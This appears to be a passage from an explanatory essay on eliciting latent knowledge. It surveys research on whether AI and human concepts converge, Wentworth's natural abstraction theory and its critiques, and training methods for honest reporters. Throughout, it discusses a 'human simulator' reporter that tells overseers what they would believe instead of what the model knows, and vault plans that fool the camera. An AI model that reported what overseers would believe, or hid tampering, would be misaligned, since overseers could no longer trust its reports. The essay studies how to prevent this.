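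## How far do the concepts of current models match each other and ours?

Researchers can test existing networks for shared concepts, but most instead measure whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar, which is easier. Researchers also need separate evidence about people, because two networks could share a concept that no human has.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name compares the images and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things.

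Huh and colleagues expected this because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also derived convergence mathematically in an idealised world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

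log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences both correspond one to one with events, its values are the same for both, so a picture network and a text network end up with the same similarities.

The SmartVault violates the one-to-one assumption, because a diamond and a convincing fake can produce the same picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledged the general problem that two models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. For example, a sentence may not capture what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

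To measure similarity, they gave two networks the same inputs and found each input's k *nearest neighbours*, the inputs whose vectors lie closest to its own. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

When one network takes pictures and the other takes text, each picture is paired with its caption. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which with k = 10 is an average of fewer than two of each input's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions in this benchmark, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise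 or a major difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that information missing from the captions explains part of the gap.

### Neighbours and distances

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) starts with a table for each network that lists the similarity of every input to every other. After centring both tables, K and L, it calculates something like a correlation between them:

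CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this score can rise simply because networks are bigger. Unrelated vectors with many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the largest entries in each table are on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Two such tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. For random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). Among the language and vision models that Gröger and colleagues went on to compare, the highest ratio of d to n was eight, at which random vectors would score about 0.89.

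Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score so that anything typical of shuffled data counted as zero. They compared language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 pairs in all, using the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Results for video models were similar, although the smaller ones matched language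 models poorly however large the language model was.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. They found no convergence even in the distances between close neighbours.

This left two possible explanations for the difference between the measures. Neighbour overlap compares small regions and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all the inputs at once and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts how many links two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. All 204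 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. It also correlated closely with neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968).

You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but the tree only partly tests this. It contains every input's link to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the two measures were bound to be related.

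Their result about distances is clearer. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference cut a link's weight by about 60%, the models kept 39% of their neighbour score and 35% of their tree score. When a 1% difference cut the weight by that much, they kept only 5.8% and 5.5%. Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but the advantage of larger models also faded, which suggests that the distances were not becoming more similar as models grew. Results for 143 pairs of video and text models followed the same pattern.

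This is modestly encouraging for translation. A method that depends on distances in the predictor matching distances in some human map of concepts would probably fail, but one that uses only which things are alike would have some shared structure to use.

Two networks can represent the same things as neighbours without sharing concepts. A real diamond and a convincing fake look alike, so they could be neighbours in both networks even if only one has a variable that separates them. Philosophers discuss a related difficulty, the *disjunction problem*, which is how to decide whether an internal state that occurs for both diamonds and fakes represents "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't settle such questions. The choice of inputs matters too. Comparing two networks on a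 thousand assorted Wikipedia pictures, for example, is unlikely to show whether they agree about fakes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data passed through a network as well as on the network itself, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

### Translation without paired examples

A more practical test is to translate one network's vectors into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for *embedding models*, which turn a piece of text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They had no list of texts with both models' vectors for each, which would have made the translation easy to learn.

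Their method, vec2vec, uses one million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. It learns to map both sets into a common space and out again, subject to three main requirements:

- A second network should not be able to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return it to where it started.
- Texts that are close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

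For one pair of models, dropping any one of these cut the share of correct matches from 91% to about zero. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

To test a translation, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the correct text's vector than to that of any other candidate. Some of the models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched on the training type of text without any translation. The harder cases are therefore models with different bases:

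| Text | Candidates | Correct, different bases | Correct, same base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% |

Vec2vec was trained only on the first type of text. Even on that type, its translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, were right between 0% and 72% of the time.

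The result in the first row is striking given Quine's and Putnam's arguments. Many dictionaries could in principle connect two sets of vectors, but here the shape of the two sets was enough to pick out nearly the right one without any labels. This makes it more plausible that we could find a translation by matching structure, without relying on human answers that a human simulator could imitate.

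The worst translations of the medical records were only 1% correct. That was still much better than chance, and they often placed the right record in the top fifth of the candidates, but they didn't distinguish between similar records. A reporter with the same weakness might detect that the vault's state has something to do with jewels and security, but not whether the diamond is there. The vectors also summarise whole texts rather than single concepts. Jha and colleagues claim convergence only for networks with the same type of data and the same objective, and the SmartVault's predictor and its owner don't have both in common. We also don't have a million vectors from the owner's brain to match.

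### Do the same features keep turning up?

*Sparse autoencoders* come closer to testing individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rewrites each of a network's activation vectors as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F

Here h is the activation vector, b is a constant, the e's are the features, and most of the z's are zero. Many features respond to something people can name, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency, so researchers often treat them as candidate concepts. If these features are the network's real concepts, retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point should produce the same features.

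Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network and the same data often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such pairs and matched their features as well as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it pointed in nearly the same direction as its match. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

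These differences come from the autoencoders, since both analysed the same network. They show that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that a developer who finds no "diamond" feature can't conclude that the network lacks that concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features come back. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, with about 16,000 features each. Some 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. (The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures may partly reflect the smaller dictionaries and a looser rule for matching features.)

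Removing the stable features damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two maps of a town might similarly cover the same streets with grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bob's two bits, likewise, could together determine the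 coin toss S although neither revealed it alone. A reporter may therefore have to read a group of directions rather than search for a single one.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features were stable, but an automatic method for describing features in words could still score highly. A convincing human label is therefore weak evidence that a network has the concept.

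Comparing different networks is harder because their vectors have different lengths and they split text into different pieces. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) note that matching separately trained dictionaries pairs up only a minority of features. They instead trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. During training, all four models had to use the same few features for the same passage, and the features computed from one model had to reconstruct the activations of the others.

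The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When each model's features were selected independently, the strengths of corresponding features were 1.8 times as correlated as those of features matched across separate dictionaries. New models could also learn to use the shared dictionary without changing it.

Training directly rewarded much of this agreement, so it doesn't show that the four models would have arrived at these features by themselves. But forcing the models to share a dictionary made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and it should have made them much worse if the models had represented largely different things. The 30% and 42% figures may therefore make networks look more different than they are. For ELK, a dictionary like this could give developers the same candidate targets in every version of a predictor,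 although developers would still have to find out which target, if any, meant "diamond".

### Do models divide up the world as people do?

Even if all networks had the same concepts, those concepts might still differ from ours. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with human ratings from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People had rated how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fitted 34 categories, such as "bird" or "furniture".

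Shani and colleagues first sorted each model's vectors for the items into clusters, without using the human categories. The clusters from each model's best layer scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern language models.

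Agreement was much weaker on how typical each item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. BERT had the highest correlation of the models they highlight, at 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at ranking the items within them.

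This is weaker evidence of a missing concept than it may seem, because the closeness of two word vectors is a crude measure and a model could store typicality in some other form. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because they needed access to the models' vectors. They argue that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. However, their measure of efficiency gives worse scores to groups whose vectors are more spread out, and the clustering method works by minimising that spread. The models' clusters therefore had a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

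Another approach is to give people and models the same task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Du and colleagues in which people and two AI models picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. The researchers summarised each group's choices with 66 dimensions, including "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and found that the models' dimensions corresponded strongly to the human ones.

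In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 of these objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used the answers to build a map of each model's concepts and compared it with a map based on millions of human choices. The maps of models with *instruction tuning*, extra training to follow requests, were significantly closer to the human map. The number of parameters made little difference. If this holds more widely, larger networks could become more like one another without becoming more like us. Instruction tuning may have helped partly because tuned models are better at answering the question as asked.

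Tests based on answers have a more serious limitation for ELK, because a model could match human judgements perfectly while using quite different concepts itself, as a human simulator would. GPT-4 may be an example. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), its similarity ratings for colours and spoken consonants reproduce the human patterns, although it had no direct experience of either. It could have learned the patterns from what people have written about colours and sounds.

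Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from text and pictures that people made or selected, which might explain much of their agreement with one another and with us. Huh and colleagues also warned that developers often aim for human-like systems, and that a system built for one narrow purpose might find shortcuts and never converge. The SmartVault's predictor also differs from most of these networks because it forecasts what will happen after a given sequence of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

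## Could natural abstractions be used to locate a human concept inside a model?

Similarity measures can show that two networks have a lot in common, but they don't identify the part of a predictor that tracks the diamond. Wentworth has sketched a way to find that part without training a reporter on human answers. Developers would calculate the predictor's own natural abstractions and look among them for the one that people call "the diamond". The calculation doesn't reward agreement with human judgements, so it isn't biased towards a human simulator.

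The calculation starts from P(video | plan), the probability the predictor gives to each possible video if the vault carries out a given plan. These probabilities may be wrong about the world, but they are the right ones to use because the goal of ELK is to find out what the predictor knows.

### The diamond in many frames

Let the observables X₁, …, Xₙ be the frames of the video. They are far from independent because they show the same room and diamond. The goal is to find a summary F(X) that accounts for most of this dependence, so that most frames are roughly independent given F.

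F would include whatever appears in many frames, such as the look of the walls, the shape of the diamond and even a tiny scratch on it. It would leave out a speck of dust that appears only in frames 192 and 193, because the speck gives no information about the other frames.

The same idea works within a frame if the observables are small patches of the picture. A few patches of wall reveal the lighting of the whole room. A few patches of the diamond reveal its position and orientation, which in turn predict what its other patches look like. There is also a pattern in how the diamond moves. If nothing pushes an object that is moving along a line, its next position is

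xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

so an object that was at 10 cm and then at 12 cm will next be at 14 cm. One can learn this rule from many different sets of three successive frames, which makes the rule itself a natural abstraction. The human concept of the diamond therefore corresponds to several of the predictor's abstractions, covering its appearance, its position at each moment and its motion.

### A screen in front of the camera

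Suppose a plan slides a screen in front of the camera halfway through the video, and the screen shows a picture of a diamond. Wentworth's test is whether details of the early diamond give any information about the late one. For example, the predictor might think there is a 30% chance that the real diamond has a visible scratch:

| What the second half shows | Late scratch, if there was an early one | Late scratch, if there was no early one | Information the early frames give about a late scratch |
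|---|---|---|---|
| The real diamond | 100% | 0% | 0.88 bits |
| A stock picture of a flawless diamond | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| A recording of the real diamond | 100% | 0% | 0.88 bits |
| The real diamond, with any scratch polished out | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

With the stock picture, the scratch is consistent across the early frames and across the late frames, but the two groups are unrelated. The calculation would find two diamonds, whereas it would find one under an honest plan. An owner who knows that the early frames show the real diamond could then conclude that the late frames don't, even if the picture on the screen would fool anyone. Polishing the diamond could cause a false alarm if the test used only the scratch, but other details, such as the cut of the stone, would still match between the early and late frames.

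The test fails if a plan with a screen leads to exactly the same probabilities for the footage as an honest plan, because any summary calculated from those probabilities will also be the same. Developers would need further information, such as the predictor's activations or its forecasts for other plans. For example, they could ask what the camera would show if the vault pulled the screen away at the end, although a sophisticated plan might interfere with that too.

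The scratch test also tracks one particular diamond, so it would raise the alarm if a thief swapped in another genuine one. The owner of an heirloom would want this, but a dealer who cares only about having a diamond of that size might not. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's annual report on his research, makes a related objection that natural latents lump together individual objects and categories such as "tree".

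### Which information survives resampling?

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes a way to calculate the summary, using a large collection of human genomes as an example. We delete one genome and draw a replacement from its probability distribution given the others. Where all the others agree, the replacement will agree too. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the replacement has about a 10% chance of carrying it. If we do this over and over, the quirks of individual genomes disappear, but whatever the genomes have in common remains.

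For the vault, the procedure would be:

1. Draw a video from the predictor's distribution.
2. Pick a frame at random and delete it.
3. Draw a new frame from the predictor's distribution, given all the other frames.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Check which facts about the original video the current one still reveals.

If we delete and redraw one frame at a time, a scratch that appears in a thousand frames survives because the other 999 still show it. But two perfect copies are enough to preserve a fact forever. For example, if someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, we can recover either the toss or the record from the other. To keep only the information that is spread across many frames, we have to redraw several frames at a time.

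Imperfect copies eventually lose the information. If the record is wrong 10% of the time and we redraw the coin and the record in turn, the latest value matches the original only about 55% of the time after ten redraws. With many copies, the loss is much slower. If we have 10,000 measurements of a stick, each accurate to about 1 cm, and redraw the length and then all the measurements, each round shifts the estimate by only about 0.01 cm. It therefore takes thousands of rounds to drift by 1 cm. In practice, the abstractions are the facts that survive many rounds of redrawing.

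*Abstractions as Redundant Information* sketches a proof that these facts also account for long-range dependence. In an infinitely large system where each part interacts directly only with its neighbours, distant parts are independent given everything that survives resampling. For a gear, the surviving fact is its rotation speed, and once that is known, the rattling of atoms on one side gives no further information about the rattling on the other.

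*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* needs only one round. It redraws every observable at once, each given the original values of the others:

P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | the other observables in x)

If a natural latent exists, each observable contains it along with some noise of its own. The redraw keeps the latent and replaces the noise, so the new observables, X′, can serve as the latent without anyone having to guess in advance what it represents. If some latent over three or more observables has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error.

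The bound can also show that no latent has both errors below a certain size. In a numerical check that used a normal distribution rather than a neural network, the observables were 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity. All 24 together estimate the quantity about 4.4 times as precisely as one alone, so the quantity itself has a redundancy error of log₂ 4.4 ≈ 2.14 bits. X′ did slightly better, at 2.13 bits, so no latent for these measurements can have both errors below 2.13/16, or about 0.13 bits.

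### Separating the diamond from the wall

The resampled video mixes all the abstractions together, including the diamond, the wall and the lighting, so developers would still have to work out which part is the diamond. They might detect that a second diamond had appeared by counting the possible values of F, but many other changes would also alter the count.

Wentworth suggested redrawing some variables more often than others. Redrawing the diamond's pixels more often should make information about the diamond fade faster than information about the wall. The parts of the summary would then separate according to where their information is stored. He hadn't worked out the mathematics when he proposed this, and someone would first have to know roughly which pixels to redraw more often.

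There has been some progress since. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one can divide a description of an electronic circuit into individual wires and transistors by looking for components of the summary that are natural latents over different chunks of the system. Eisenstat's condensation is another way to separate concepts. Neither method has yet produced a list of the concepts in a video predictor.

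### The cost of the calculation

A picture of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so developers can't list every frame with its probability. Resampling avoids the list, but each redraw still takes a lot of computation. A video predictor usually works forwards in time, while step 3 requires a frame that fits both the earlier and later frames. To redraw the first frame of a 1,000-frame video, we could take 100 candidates and calculate how probable the rest of the video would be after each, which takes about 100,000 frame predictions.

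*Abstractions as Redundant Information* described the calculation as roughly tractable for small models but too slow for large ones, where the interesting results were likely to be. Using the predictor's internal variables as observables instead of pixels would take less compute, but developers would then have to decide how to divide the activations into parts.

### Facts the predictor never works out

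The predictor may not calculate what happens to the diamond behind the screen. Its training rewards only accurate predictions of the footage, and from that point on the footage shows the screen. An efficient predictor could forecast the picture on the screen and ignore the rest of the room, much as a video game may skip drawing rooms the player can't see.

Wentworth replies that the predictor may still have learned rules for how objects move, and that developers could run these rules forward themselves. If the diamond was at 40 cm in the last two frames before the screen appeared, the rule for motion puts it at 2 × 40 − 40 = 40 cm in the next frame, and keeps it there until something pushes it. If one of the vault's arms was holding the diamond, the rules for arms, learned from plans where the camera could see the arms, might predict that the arm carries it out of the door.

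This could work for a machine that is often shown operating in the predictor's training footage. It is less promising for a thief who always stays out of view. If the footage never depends on the thief, training doesn't push the predictor to represent one, and without the thief the simulation would leave the diamond where it was. Small errors also add up. If the simulation had a 0.1% chance of losing track of the diamond at each frame, it would do so in 63% of 1,000-frame runs.

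The theory doesn't yet explain how to extract the rules either. *The Plan − 2025 Update* notes that natural latents might identify which variables belong in a law, but reveal little about the law itself. It also lists filling in realistic small-scale detail from a large-scale summary as an unsolved problem. A simulation may need to do this when the outcome depends on such detail.

By the standard of Christiano and colleagues, a predictor that ignores the hidden diamond has no knowledge of it to elicit, so running its rules forward would produce new knowledge. The owner loses the diamond either way. But the predictor still has to anticipate that a screen will cover the camera, so the owner could reject any plan that leads to this without knowing what happens behind the screen. Developers could also train the predictor on videos in which screens later come down, so that it has to keep track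 of what they hide.

### Soares, Chan, Lang and Jenner on the mathematics

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the mathematics behind the proposal. He shared Wentworth's hope that concepts like "tree" and "window" might resemble the energy of a gas, in that even a superintelligence would have to use them, and he had tried to develop a similar theory himself. But he found that the theorem Wentworth offered in support applied only to infinitely many variables, while real objects such as windows are finite in number.

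This complaint matters because large finite cases need not approach the infinite one. Soares constructed an example in which the information that variables shared in the infinite case was not the limit of what they shared in the finite cases. The theorem therefore gave no estimate for a thousand windows or a thousand frames of video. He thought somebody could probably repair the theorem, but that Wentworth had claimed more for his results than they supported. Soares also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used.

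Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. He added that their discussions took place when he was especially confident in the mathematics, but he doubted that this fully explained their different impressions.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also published a critique in 2023, after writing out full proofs of two of the programme's theorems. They shared the concern about infinite limits. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but a theorem about infinite distances would miss it because noise erases all trace of the rotation long before it reaches another galaxy.

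They also pointed out that the theory's measure of information doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information about the input and still be useless for recovering it. A summary of the vault could likewise contain the diamond's location in a form that nobody could decode.

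Another objection was that the information variables share depends on which variables we choose. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either reveals which side the other is on. We could instead describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and these two numbers may share no information. Wentworth replied that variables describing small regions of space are preferable because physical interactions are local. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists often find midpoints and distances useful. Wentworth's answer seems reasonable for raw video, because pixels and frames already divide up space and time. It is less helpful for a network's activations, which have no comparable layout.

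*Abstractions as Redundant Information* called it "basically proven" that small summaries capture what matters at a distance, although the theorems didn't address how large the summaries were. Chan, Lang and Jenner disputed this claim in particular. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and that the theory needed to cover representation and finite systems. But he defended his informal style, arguing that formalising definitions that may turn out to be wrong wastes effort.

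The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He had run small checks on networks that handle handwritten digits, and was more interested in finding the right theory than in producing evidence that would persuade others.

### What the programme has produced since

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents largely answers the complaint about infinity, since it works for as few as two observables and includes explicit errors. On resampling, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed in August 2025 that if a latent is nearly redundant over two observables, a version redrawn from one of them alone is nearly redundant too, with errors measured by KL divergence. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. About two months after the original claim, *Resampling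 Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proved a similar result for both redundancy and mediation, using Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure errors.

Gillen also searched numerically for the best latents in a family of two-variable distributions. Harwood reports that the best latent without random noise was a copy of one variable when the two were closely related, and a constant when they were only weakly related. Neither latent would reveal a hidden concept to a developer who had only two noisy views of the vault.

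Other foundations are unfinished. In 2025, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for settling whether two observables always have a largest redundant latent that is nearly free of random noise, and its authors claimed half of it themselves. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers.

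The most direct attempt to apply the theory to a trained network came before these results. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of a standard image generator. They hoped to find natural latents inside the network and change them, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing anything else. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Wentworth had earlier reported some success with a small network trained on handwritten digits, but he had counted any natural-looking change as a success. By the end of 2024, the two had started another project with an image generator.

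*The Plan − 2025 Update* reports no result from that project or any other test on a trained network. It says the main focus has moved from natural latents to finding the next piece of the theory. Kirchner's 2026 work on condensation used trained language models, but not to locate a particular human concept.

The update also describes working in the opposite direction: researchers would train networks with different designs on images or video, look for regularities in how they represent the world, and use these to learn what natural abstractions are. Wentworth considers this side of the problem much less well understood than the mathematics of physical systems. This approach would change the role of the theory, because the ELK proposal needs a definition of natural abstractions before anyone can look for the diamond.

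## If a shared concept exists, will training produce the reporter that uses it?

Suppose the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about diamonds, and the predictor has a variable that tracks whether the diamond is in the vault. Training could still produce a reporter that ignores this variable, because the human simulator fits the training answers just as well as the direct translator. Developers need another way to favour the direct translator, such as harder training cases or a penalty on reporters that work in suspicious ways. Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples to such proposals often assume a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours. If the predictor does share our concepts, some of these counterexamples fail, but others become more serious.

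### Mistakes in the training answers

Only some mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from those an AI could learn to predict. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong button, no reporter can predict when, so the truth is still the best guess. But if labellers always mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, a reporter scores higher by calling that glass diamond too.

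Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A second AI system could point out how the person might be wrong, so that doubtful cases drop out of the training set. The remaining error rate would still have to be very low. For a reporter that learns from 10,000 answers, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be low enough, but one that needs a billion answers might require fewer than one mistake in a billion. Developers could also look for the few answers that most influence the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases, and recheck or discard them. Christiano and colleagues were more worried that the two reporters tie even when nobody makes any mistakes.

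### Harder training cases

One way to break the tie is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observer, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observer thinks of three others, checks for those and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws, gets it right. This second reporter would still fail when the AI system exploits a flaw that no human knows about.

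AI assistants could first teach people more about the world, so that people can operate the vault in ways they couldn't have thought of before. Christiano and colleagues object that a predictor may learn things by gradient descent that would take far more computation to discover and explain as science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

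A more speculative method, *imitative generalisation*, searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt the improved picture and use it to label cases. But the picture that predicts best may not include the concept of a diamond, and then people can't use it to say where the diamond is.

This last counterexample is much weaker if "diamond" is a natural abstraction, because a picture that predicts well should then include it. A shared concept also makes the operator's answers more useful. The predictor would already have a variable for the diamond, but it has no obvious reason to represent what an ideally thorough person would conclude, so a reporter would have to work that out itself. A few staged thefts might then be enough to make the direct translator the easiest reporter to learn.

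The staged thefts still allow another easy option, reporting what the *operator* believes. The training answers are the operator's beliefs, and the predictor may track those beliefs because they affect what the operator does next. When the AI system chooses the plan, there is no operator, so it is unclear what such a reporter would output.

### Penalising complexity

Training could also favour the shorter of two reporters that fit the answers. This favours the wrong one if the predictor's variables are so unlike ours that the direct translator is longer.

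Christiano and colleagues gave an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. Their imaginary predictor considers every possible history of the grid. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the changes in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only people's rules for how the objects behave. The length of those rules grows more slowly, so the human simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

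This predictor has enough computing power to track every cell, so it doesn't need a variable that represents a moving object. A predictor with limited computing power could save a lot of computation by having one. If it does, the direct translator only needs to store where to find the variable, not the pattern of cells. Picking one variable out of a trillion takes log₂ 10¹² ≈ 40 bits, far fewer than any description of how people reason about the world, so the counterexample fails in this case.

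However, the predictor may also have a variable for what people believe. Christiano and colleagues thought that a realistic predictor would already need a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They concentrated on reporters that model people from scratch, which they expected to be harder to rule out. If the predictor shares our concepts, the reporters that reuse its model of people are harder to rule out instead. A 40-bit direct translator is much simpler than a human simulator built from scratch, but no simpler than one that can look up a belief in 40 bits.

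A belief about the diamond is often as natural a concept as the diamond itself, by the standard of redundancy. A person's belief that the diamond is gone shows in what they say, what they write in a report and whether they call the police, so one could recover the belief from any of these. Different people who watch the same video will also usually reach the same conclusion.

But the belief may be harder to use. Representing beliefs does little to help a predictor trained only on footage of an empty room, although it helps a language model a lot. The human simulator also has to compute what someone *would* believe if they saw the predicted video, even if nobody in the predicted scene ever sees it. A variable for the beliefs of people in the scene doesn't provide this, so the reporter would have to apply the predictor's model of people to an imaginary viewer. That extra computation gives the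 direct translator a small advantage.

A predictor with no model of people could still have a variable for whether the picture shows a diamond. When tampering is clumsy, people notice it and answer that the diamond is gone, even though the picture still shows one. Such cases rule out a reporter that reads only that variable, but not one that reads the viewer's belief.

If the two reporters are about equally short, a few mistakes in the training answers can determine which one training favours. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 answers contain predictable mistakes. To reproduce them, a direct translator would need a list of exceptions, which takes about 111 bits to specify. This hardly matters if the human simulator needs a million bits to model people from scratch, but if it needs only 40 bits, the mistakes make it much shorter than the direct translator. Real training only roughly favours short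 solutions, but the example shows how a shared concept can make clean data more important.

### Penalising slow reporters and late variables

A human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, even to answer one simple question. A direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, so penalising computation time might favour it. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons this could fail. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a direct translator may have to examine so many of them that it is slow too. The training cases may also be too easy to slow down a human simulator, and very hard cases, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, could defeat the direct translator as well. Christiano and colleagues still thought that a clever choice of cases might make the penalty work.

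If the model has a variable for the diamond, the first of these obstacles disappears, because the direct translator only has to look that variable up. But a variable for what a human would believe would make the human simulator just as fast.

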